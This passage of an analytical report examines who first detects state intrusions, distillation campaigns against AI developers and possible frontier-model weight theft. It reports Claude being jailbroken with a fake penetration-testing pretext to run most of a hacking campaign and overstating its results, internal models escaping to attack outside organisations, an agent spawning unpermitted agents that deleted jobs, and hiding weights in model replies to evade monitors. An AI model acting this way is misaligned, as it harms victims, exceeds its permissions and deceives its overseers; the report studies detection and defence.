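| Stuxnet, 2010 | Iranian customer, whose computers kept restarting | VirusBlokAda; others later understood its purpose | VirusBlokAda told Microsoft and other companies | At least a year |
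| NSA tools taken through Kaspersky software, 2014 or 2015 (disputed) | Israeli intelligence, inside Kaspersky's network | The same | Israel told the NSA | Not public |
| Duqu 2.0, 2015 | Kaspersky, as victim | Kaspersky | Kaspersky told Microsoft about a flaw, then the public | Probably months |
| Democratic National Committee, 2015–16 | Intelligence services | The same | The FBI told the committee | Not public; the committee found the hackers over seven months after the first call |
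| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Justice Department, as victim | FireEye, as victim | FireEye told SolarWinds and the public | About 23 months |
| Japan's defence networks, 2020 | NSA, by unknown means | NSA | The NSA told Japan | Not public |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Volexity, at two customers | Volexity | Volexity told Microsoft | About a month |
| Volt Typhoon, 2021–23 | Disputed: US intelligence or Microsoft | Disputed | The FBI told some victims | About two years; at least five in some networks |
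| Storm-0558, 2023 | State Department, as victim | State Department; Microsoft identified the forged tokens | The department told Microsoft | At least five weeks |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2023–24 | Microsoft, as victim | Microsoft | Microsoft told customers and agencies | About seven weeks |
| Salt Typhoon, made public in 2024 | CISA, on federal networks, by its director's account | Not clear | Law enforcement followed CISA's lead to the wider campaign | Up to two years |
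| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Varied by victim | Mandiant, in the campaign it described | Mandiant told the public | 393 days on average |
| Cisco firewalls, 2025 | Government agencies investigating government victims | The agencies and Cisco | The agencies told Cisco | Not public |

Fifteen famous cases are too few, and too far from a random sample, to support a percentage, but they do suggest some patterns. An intelligence service seems to have noticed the intrusion first at the State Department in 2014, the Democratic National Committee, the NSA and Japan's defence networks. All four victims were government or political bodies. Volt Typhoon may be an exception, since its victims included private companies.

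Intelligence services may watch most closely for attacks on governments, or they may be just as likely to detect attacks on companies, but officials have less reason to discuss those with reporters. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

Several of the victims that found their own intruders were unusual too. Google, Kaspersky, FireEye and Microsoft all employed specialists in this kind of attack, which most companies cannot afford.

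### How selection effects distort the record

The public record probably understates how often intelligence services know about an intrusion first, because they protect their sources. Leaks have the opposite effect. The Dutch operation became public because officials wanted to talk about it, but officials rarely disclose the campaigns they missed. Secrecy probably has the larger effect, since an agency can keep quiet about a success for decades.

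Vendors have the opposite incentive. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared reports from security companies with those from independent research centres and concluded that the companies' reports serve as advertising as well as intelligence. The companies study only some threats and publish only some of what they find, favouring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. They neglect attacks on charities, activists and journalists, who can't pay for expensive protection. Vendors look more important than they are because their discoveries reach the public, while those of governments and victims often do not. Their selective reporting also makes the typical victim look richer and better defended than it is.

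Vendors stay silent about some discoveries, especially when the hackers appear to work for a friendly government. Ronald Prins, who founded the Dutch security company Fox-IT, said it had not published what it knew about the Regin malware because doing so might interfere with American and British operations (quoted in CyberScoop's *In the opaque world of government hacking, private firms grapple with allegiances*). A former employee of CrowdStrike said that CrowdStrike had seen no advantage in being the first to write about American or allied operations. Other vendors warn officials before they publish. A former US intelligence official told CyberScoop that such warnings had given the government extra time to remove its software from infected machines.

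The companies that answered CyberScoop's questions all said they block malicious software whoever made it, so their customers may be protected even when the public hears nothing. Because of this silence, the record understates vendors' discoveries of Western operations, but that probably matters less than the publicity vendors give to Chinese and Russian ones.

Regin was also hard to recognise. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, found one piece of it because that piece conflicted with a Microsoft update on a customer's server. Many months passed before anyone connected the piece to a larger espionage tool. Companies sometimes share such fragments as ordinary malicious software, so the first party to see a state's tool may not recognise it. Whoever identifies it later will then get the credit in the public record.

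Many laws require companies to report the theft of customers' personal details but not of designs or trade secrets, which are what spies usually want. John Grim, who led the writing of Verizon's espionage report, said in Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain* that many successful espionage breaches go unreported for this reason, or because nobody detects them. A company that finds a spy in its network, removes him and says nothing does not appear in any list of famous cases, so the record understates how many intrusions victims discover themselves.

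The effect on Mandiant's figures is less clear. Victims that can handle an intruder on their own may never call Mandiant, which would make its 52 percent too low. But organisations with weak security and little money may not call either, and since they are probably the least likely to notice an intruder, leaving them out would make the figure too high.

No statistics include intrusions that nobody has detected. Suppose ten companies are hacked and only six ever discover the intrusion, with a median dwell time of 122 days. The published median is then 122 days. If the four undiscovered intrusions were counted as longer than the other six, the median for all ten would fall between the two slowest discoveries, which might have taken a year or more. Published dwell times for espionage are therefore likely to be too short, and governments, vendors and victims all look better at detection than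 they are.

Undetected intrusions also make it harder to compare governments with everyone else. When hackers leave no useful trace on the victim's network, watching the hackers may be the only way to learn of the theft. Outsiders cannot tell whether intelligence services miss these thefts too or know of many and keep quiet. If they are keeping quiet, the record leaves out the cases where they have the greatest advantage.

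## Who has noticed first when AI companies were the target?

AI companies are newer targets than defence ministries and telephone networks, and fewer cases are public. As of early December 2026, no developer or government is known to have confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Thieves have targeted other material, including internal discussions, chip designs and the answers that models give to customers. The target company usually noticed first, though sometimes very late.

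### The break-in that OpenAI did not report

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and copied details about the company's technology. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people who knew about the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

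The company may have been right about the hacker, but nobody outside it could check. A victim can see which accounts and IP addresses an intruder used, and the FBI can then ask whether anyone has seen those addresses before, as investigators did in the SolarWinds case. The FBI also could not warn other AI developers about the intruder, because it did not know about him.

The story came out through Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the break-in and wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep out Chinese and other foreign spies. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he alluded to the break-in on a podcast. The company disputed his description of its security and said the memo was not why he had left. If he and the newspaper's sources had kept quiet, the break-in would probably still be unknown. Other developers may have had similar break-ins and handled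 them the same way.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022. The files described the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers but included no model weights. According to the Justice Department's indictment, Ding pasted the material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, which helped him evade the company's monitoring. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

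Google found the Aurora hackers in its own network in 2009, but Ding, an employee with a valid login, was harder to notice. Google first detected him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese AI start-up. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about nineteen months before. The FBI searched his home just over a week later.

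Google had the evidence all along, because Ding had moved the files from its network to its own cloud. Its investigators found the uploads quickly once they had a reason to look, which was Ding's pitch to investors. Anyone in the room could have reported that pitch. The information was a kind of intelligence about the thief's activities, but no spy agency is known to have supplied it.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. They cited Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, and his plans to help organisations controlled by the Chinese state. They did not have to prove that anyone in the Chinese government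 had asked him to steal, so the verdict leaves open whether anyone did.

### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in one of its conference rooms, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the criminal complaint that followed.

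OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it had come from, and concluded that an employee had planted it a few days earlier. The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the man, a 35-year-old engineer, near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which recorded him going in and checking behind the television. He had also repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI told the FBI and dismissed him, and he was under arrest by 9 October.

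The victim again noticed first, and this time it called the FBI quickly. The footage and the questions about meeting rooms might have raised suspicion earlier, but they seem to have meant little to anyone until someone found the device.

Nobody has publicly linked the recorder to a state. The engineer is a Saudi citizen, but that is not evidence that he worked for the Saudi government. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

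### Distillation, from private complaints to public accusations

Distillation leaves far more evidence than these thefts did. The distiller sends questions to a model as any customer would, often through accounts that break the developer's rules, and trains its own model on the answers. It need not break into the developer's network, so distillation is not a state intrusion even when the distiller's government approves of it. But it is the only way of taking from AI companies about which both developers and intelligence agencies have published details.

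The earliest known warning came from a cloud provider. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, told OpenAI, Bloomberg reported in January 2025. OpenAI began raising concerns in private soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model that month, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

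OpenAI set out its complaint in a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, more than a year later. The News International reported that OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees and had detected new ways of disguising where requests came from.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

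A single request from a distiller can look ordinary. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company becomes suspicious when variations of the same request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. The distillers often bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

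To find out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It says the data led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

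Outsiders cannot check these counts, and Anthropic had a political interest in publishing them. The company supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argued in the same post that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. Still, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told Congress in written testimony that by April Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

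On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly based in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He said the administration planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, including the tactics used, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The promise suggests officials thought they knew something the developers did not. But Anthropic had said in February that it was giving technical details to the authorities, so some of what the government knew had come from the developers.

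Anthropic's largest known case had begun the day before the memo. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, the company accused people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) carried the Reuters report on the letter. Anthropic identified the operators and wrote to Congress within five days of the last exchange, so it must have noticed the campaign quickly or been following it already.

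It is less clear who noticed the next case first. Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said Moonshot had done this with a "sophisticated internal platform" it had built, which could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* pointed out that he did not say how the government had learned this.

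Anthropic's head of public policy thanked Kratsios for speaking out, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). The government may have told Anthropic about the alleged theft, Anthropic may have told the government, or each may have seen part of it. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

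### What the agencies' advisory added

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The table compares their claims with what Anthropic had already made public. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write.)

| Chinese company | Anthropic's public count | What the agencies reported |
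|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Used outputs from 12 American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Used Claude and Gemini outputs to improve M2 in late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, April to June 2026 | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
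| StepFun | Not named | Used Claude and GPT-5 outputs to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | Not named | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude by mid-2026 |

The agencies were vaguer about scale than the developers. They reported millions of exchanges by all six companies together, while Anthropic alone had counted about 45 million by four of them. The agencies also named two more companies, reported an earlier period of activity by Alibaba, and covered four American developers at once. No single developer could have covered all four from its own records, but an agency could have done so by collecting reports from each.

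The claims about which outputs trained which models are more interesting, because Anthropic can see what Moonshot's accounts asked and what Claude replied, but not what Moonshot did with the replies. The agencies also described the Chinese companies' own systems. According to the advisory, some companies tested the quality of the answers they received to find out whether a developer was deliberately degrading them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies described central systems that removed identifying data and chose routes to the American models partly by price. The agencies also wrote that StepFun had organised its employees' accounts into shared pools.

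This suggests that the agencies had intelligence from the attacker's side, such as intercepted messages or a source inside one of the companies. The NSA, which co-wrote the advisory, may lawfully watch Chinese AI companies because they are foreign organisations. But the agencies do not say how they knew which outputs had trained which models, and there are more ordinary explanations.

The advisory's information may have come from the developers. Anthropic had watched MiniMax from the first requests to the release of the finished model, and could match the timing to MiniMax's published plans. The advisory also repeats a detail Anthropic had published in February, that MiniMax changed targets within 24 hours. A developer can sometimes guess from what the accounts asked why a distiller wanted its outputs, especially if the distiller soon releases a model that is good at the same tasks.

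Chinese companies and their researchers also described some of what they were doing in public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and concluded that Chinese organisations were finding more sophisticated ways to train their models on the outputs of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A patient reader of Chinese could have learned a good deal from public documents, although published papers are less likely to reveal how a company hides its accounts.

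The agencies' dates also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek took data from the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of the 12 came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had released the first versions of R1 and V3 by January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025, but the period they give would still be wrong. Someone summarising secret material for the public, or merging lists from several developers, could easily have made this mistake, but someone working directly from DeepSeek's training records should not have.

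The advisory is some evidence that US intelligence can see into Chinese AI companies, and its claims about their internal systems are the strongest part of that evidence. It is weak evidence that the government noticed distillation first, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all seen parts of the distillation before the agencies published anything. However, an agency with a secret source might have known long before it was willing to say so.

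The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but made no firm claim that the Chinese state was behind the campaigns. The government could have known about the campaigns and approved of them without ordering them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the work.

### The hackers who used Claude

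The records that expose distillers can also expose hackers attacking someone else. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It investigated for about ten days and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to break into other organisations. Anthropic published its findings that November.

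The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting through stolen data. People stepped in only for a few important decisions.

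Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and contacted the authorities. It has not said whether any victims already knew. Some security researchers criticised the report for omitting the server addresses and other technical details that defenders need to search their own networks. Outsiders therefore cannot test the attribution to China, or tell whether a victim, a security company or an intelligence service had noticed the same hackers earlier.

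The case shows that AI developers can also detect state intrusions. Because the hackers were its customers, Anthropic could read their instructions to Claude and what Claude did in response, at many targets at once. An intelligence service would normally have to break into the hackers' computers to see as much.

But these records are not a complete list of victims. Claude sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so investigators still had to find out which break-ins were real. And Anthropic can watch hackers this way only while they use models on its service. Hackers who download an openly available model and run it on their own machines don't appear in any developer's records, and hackers running a stolen copy of Claude wouldn't either.

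### Why distillation is a poor guide to the theft of weights

The developers' success against distillers is weak evidence that they would notice someone copying their weights. A distiller has to use the developer's service repeatedly, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetition. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, perhaps through an administrator's account or a supplier's system that customers never touch, and the records of customers' requests would show nothing unusual. The distillers who were caught may also be the ones who took the most. A company that took a few thousand carefully chosen answers might have escaped notice.

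Distillers are also easier to identify than spies. Anthropic could compare its records with the public profiles of Moonshot's staff and with MiniMax's published plans, but a military hacking unit publishes neither. Distillers also usually want to sell or give away what they make. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, anyone could compare its answers with Claude's, whereas a state that had stolen weights could keep the model for its own use.

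Confirmed leaks of model weights have come to light because someone posted the files online. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating through the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and users noticed that it behaved much like one from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's network, because the developer had already given the files to other people. No state is known to have been involved in either case.

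Past distillation cases may be a better guide to what a government could find out. If US agencies learned from a source inside DeepSeek or Moonshot which data went into which model, that source might also notice a stolen American model on the company's computers. The source would be much less useful if a Chinese intelligence service stole the weights and kept them to itself.

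## Would a government be the first to know that a frontier model had been stolen?

A government would probably not be the first to know if the developer's monitoring worked during the theft. The developer has its best chance of noticing while the weights are leaving its network, which may take only a few hours. If it misses that chance, most of the remaining evidence is wherever the thief has taken the model, so an intelligence service watching the thief is most likely to find out first. Quite possibly, nobody would find out for years. No state has been confirmed to have stolen a frontier model, so this judgement rests on the steps a theft would involve and on how earlier intrusions came to light.

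### From the break-in to the stolen model's use

State hackers who want the weights of an American company's best model have to get into the company's systems, copy the weights, move them out and store them. They can then run the model in secret or use it in ways that other people can see.

| Stage | Who could notice | What they might see |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The developer or a supplier; an intelligence service already watching the hackers | An odd login or an unknown device; preparations for the break-in |
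| Copying | The developer; its cloud provider, if the weights are on rented machines | An unfamiliar program or account reading the weights |
| Exfiltration | The developer; its cloud provider; the owner of any server on the route; an intelligence service abroad | A very large transfer, or a small one that goes on for weeks |
| Storage | An intelligence service; a company whose server the thief has rented | Terabytes of unexplained files, or messages about them |
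| Private use | An intelligence service | Chips and engineers assigned to a model that nobody there trained |
| Visible use | The developer, independent researchers, victims of attacks | A model that behaves like the developer's |

RAND's 2024 study of weight security, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to get at model weights, including stolen passwords, unknown software flaws, bribed employees and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of the 38 somewhere. Some avoid the network altogether. An employee who carries the weights out on a drive leaves no record of a large network transfer, although a camera or door log might help reveal the theft.

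Copying a model's weights is harder to spot because the developer's own servers read them all the time. Every machine that runs the model for customers has to load the weights into memory, so hackers who take over one of those machines don't have to open a file that is rarely used.

Once the weights leave the company's systems, the developer's logs no longer record what happens to them. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes. Running the model is cheap compared with training it; in 2024 RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights. A small team could probably test a stolen model on a few machines in one room. A state that wanted thousands of hackers or analysts to use it would need far more chips, and many more people would know about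 it.

If the thief released the model, the developer could compare its answers with those of the original. A close resemblance would not prove theft, because distillation can also make two models answer alike. Comparing the weights would show whether the model had been stolen, but a state that had stolen it is unlikely to hand over its copy. If the state used the model to break into other networks, the victims might detect the intrusion without learning which model it had used.

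### How stealing weights differs from stealing email

The hackers who read the State Department's email in 2023 left a record each time they opened messages, and they kept coming back because new email arrived every day. A thief who wants model weights may need only one successful transfer, which would give defenders fewer chances to notice.

RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes and thought their size would make theft easier to monitor or prevent. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits the connection to ten megabits per second, the same file takes more than 18 days, and an analyst has a reasonable chance of noticing before the transfer finishes. Without such a limit, the theft could be over before anyone has looked at the first alert. Even the State Department, which was fast, took three days to confirm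 its intrusion.

Weights are also in fewer places than email, which is spread across all the mailboxes and laptops in a government department. RAND recommends keeping every copy of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, but developers have a commercial reason to use more, because each data centre that runs the model needs a copy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed only four ways for customers to reach Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model: its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

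The biggest difference from the Storm-0558 case is that someone who has copied a model's weights can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like, without connecting to the developer's systems again. Storm-0558 had to use its stolen key on Microsoft's own service.

However, developers now replace their best models every few months, so a state that stole one in January might want its successor by summer. To get it, the state would have to break in again or keep its access, and either would give the developer another chance to notice. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that a long programme of weight theft would stay hidden, even if the first theft did.

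### The developer controls the exits

The developer knows where its weights are supposed to be, who may read them and how much data normally leaves its network. Nobody else knows all of this. The developer can also close off the quick and quiet ways of stealing the weights, which limits what a theft could look like.

Anthropic's February 2026 report describes ten such controls. The company limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to detect. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations, even with a valid password or token. The company collects its logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies. A hacker who stole one employee's login would have to get past several of these controls, and each failed attempt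 could raise an alarm.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the developer learns of a theft before the government does. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model from a fictional company called OpenBrain. An older AI model that monitors the company's network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. China still gets the model, but the company and the government learn of the theft almost at once.

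The scene is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often such monitoring would work, but it is plausible. An AI monitor can read far more logs than a human team can, and it doesn't become less attentive after repeated false alarms, which are a large part of why people ignore real ones. The theft in the story is also easy to detect because the thieves move the weights quickly and in bulk.

A more patient thief could use a server under their control to hide small pieces of the weights in the wording of the model's replies to customers, then collect the replies. This would avoid any large transfer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposed catching this by checking the replies on a separate server. The scheme reduced what a thief could smuggle out to 0.5 percent or less, with few false alarms. But it detects only messages hidden in the model's replies, and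 the paper says the scheme cannot protect the weights on its own.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses a difficulty with this kind of check. The developer can rerun a customer's prompt on a trusted server and see whether the reply matches. But tiny rounding differences in the calculations sometimes change replies innocently, and a thief who changes the replies only a little at a time can hide among these differences.

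Their method first measures how often whole replies fail to match when nothing is wrong. It then keeps a running score that grows when mismatches are more common than expected. In methods of this type, known as e-processes, the score starts at 1. If nobody has tampered with the server, the chance that the score will ever reach 100 is at most 1 in 100, so the developer can monitor for years without accumulating false alarms. This guarantee holds only if normal traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to set up the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models and included an attack designed to stay within normal variation. One of the three researchers, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic, so at least one developer has someone thinking about the problem.

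Developers' recent record of detecting what leaves their own systems is less reassuring. On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The victim disclosed the attack first, though OpenAI may already have known about it.

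Two weeks later Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured. Members of Congress wrote in a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) that the models had hacked these companies "without Anthropic's knowledge".

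These cases show that a developer controls the exits only if it knows where they all are, including those its contractors manage. None of the cases involved the theft of weights, which developers presumably guard more closely than a test environment.

Another incident at Anthropic is more relevant to the problem of silent copying. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report of the same name, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and staff found out about them only because one deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. If the agent had only copied something, there would have been no damage to notice.

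In April 2026 Anthropic also needed outside help to discover that contractors were using models they were not supposed to have. The contractors worked for data-labelling companies and had exploited a flaw to get an access key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company learned of this from a tip after the route had been open for several weeks, and it shut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but this was an ordinary external notification, in which the developer responded quickly to a problem it had not detected itself.

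### How well the developers can keep states out

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 (SL-3) on RAND's five-level security scale. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

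Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair criticism of any precise rating, because an outsider may miss both controls that work well and weaknesses that only an insider could see.

But the objection makes little difference to the main finding, because Anthropic's account of its own security is much the same. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that its protections were meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, and that stopping sophisticated insiders or states with new kinds of attack would take more security than it had achieved. In the August edition, according to the blogger's summary, Anthropic still excluded states and added that no frontier developer met that standard. Anthropic knows its own defences better than its competitors', so its claim about itself is the stronger one.

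The August report also gives reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Developers are adding computing capacity from many providers, whose security varies. The models are improving faster than the defences. And as developers make distillation and other kinds of misuse harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a system can "likely thwart", not how likely a developer is to detect a theft. A level 1 system should stop amateurs, and a level 2 system should stop professionals who make a moderate effort or attack without a particular target. A level 3 system should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 covers most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, the kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year. Level 5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

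To reach these levels, a developer must meet requirements for detection. Even at level 1, RAND asks for a log of who has had access. At level 2, the developer has to log every sensitive interaction and keep track of copies of the weights on its network. Level 3 adds automated searches for anomalies, frequent checks for intruders and decoys that only an intruder would touch. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave and protects the monitoring logs, so that an intruder who has taken over the software cannot simply erase them.

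RAND does not estimate how likely a developer at any level is to detect an intrusion, or how soon. A company with excellent logs can also fall short of level 3 because its supplier checks are weak. The reported ratings are therefore good evidence that a determined state could get in, but much weaker evidence about whether it could do so unnoticed. A company at level 3 should have at least some of the tools needed to detect a state's hackers, even if it could not stop them.

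Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Isolation and restricted access would help companies detect theft as well as prevent it, because unusual access is easier to recognise when fewer people and machines have a legitimate reason to touch the weights. Rosen acknowledged that such measures could also slow the development of new models, which gives companies in a close race a reason to put them off.

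### The cloud provider can see underneath

When a developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider controls the layer below the developer's software and can see when someone copies a whole virtual machine, how much data leaves the data center and where it goes. An intruder who had taken over the developer's accounts and switched off its logging might not be able to switch off the provider's. The large providers might also be renting a server to the thief, and they have some of the best security teams in the world.

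Microsoft's 2024 warning to OpenAI about DeepSeek is some precedent for a provider noticing first, but Microsoft missed Storm-0558's forged tokens on its own service.

The provider's main difficulty is that it doesn't know which transfers the developer has approved. Developers routinely move several terabytes of weights to another data centre when they add capacity, and a theft by someone with an administrator's login could look the same to the provider. The developer knows its own habits better, as the State Department did in 2023.

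Developers also have good reasons to limit what providers can see. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own AI models, and a provider's employee could be bribed to steal the weights. RAND's level 4 includes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. This protects the weights from people at the provider, but it also gives the provider's security team less evidence of a theft. The team could still see how much data was leaving, but not what it was.

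A provider is most likely to be the first to know when the thief breaks into the provider's own systems, or when the developer has agreed with it beforehand what normal traffic looks like. If the provider has to guess, it may well not alert an important customer about a transfer that is probably legitimate.

### A government can watch the thief

The strongest argument for the government is that it can still detect the theft long after the transfer, which may last hours. To benefit from the theft, the thief has to store the model and run it for months. Engineers have to get it working, someone has to allocate chips, and its users have to know roughly what it is. These people are mostly abroad, where American law gives the NSA much more freedom than it has on a developer's network. Any of them may write an indiscreet message or decide to work for another country.

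An intelligence service might hear of a theft before it happens, just as the Dutch watched Cozy Bear prepare its attack on the State Department. After a theft, it could learn as much as the French did from Vetrov, whose documents listed thefts from many victims. The agencies' advisory on distillation suggests that they may already know some of what happens inside Chinese AI companies.

RAND reports that many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Some governments must therefore know much more than the published record shows. But the experts may have known of some attacks because their own side carried them out, which wouldn't show that governments are good at detecting attacks by others.

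An intelligence service can learn only from the people it is watching. A state could restrict a stolen model to a few dozen people in one building with no internet connection. American agencies took seven years to learn of China's W-88 document. A well-run theft of model weights could stay hidden for as long, and by then the model would be largely obsolete.

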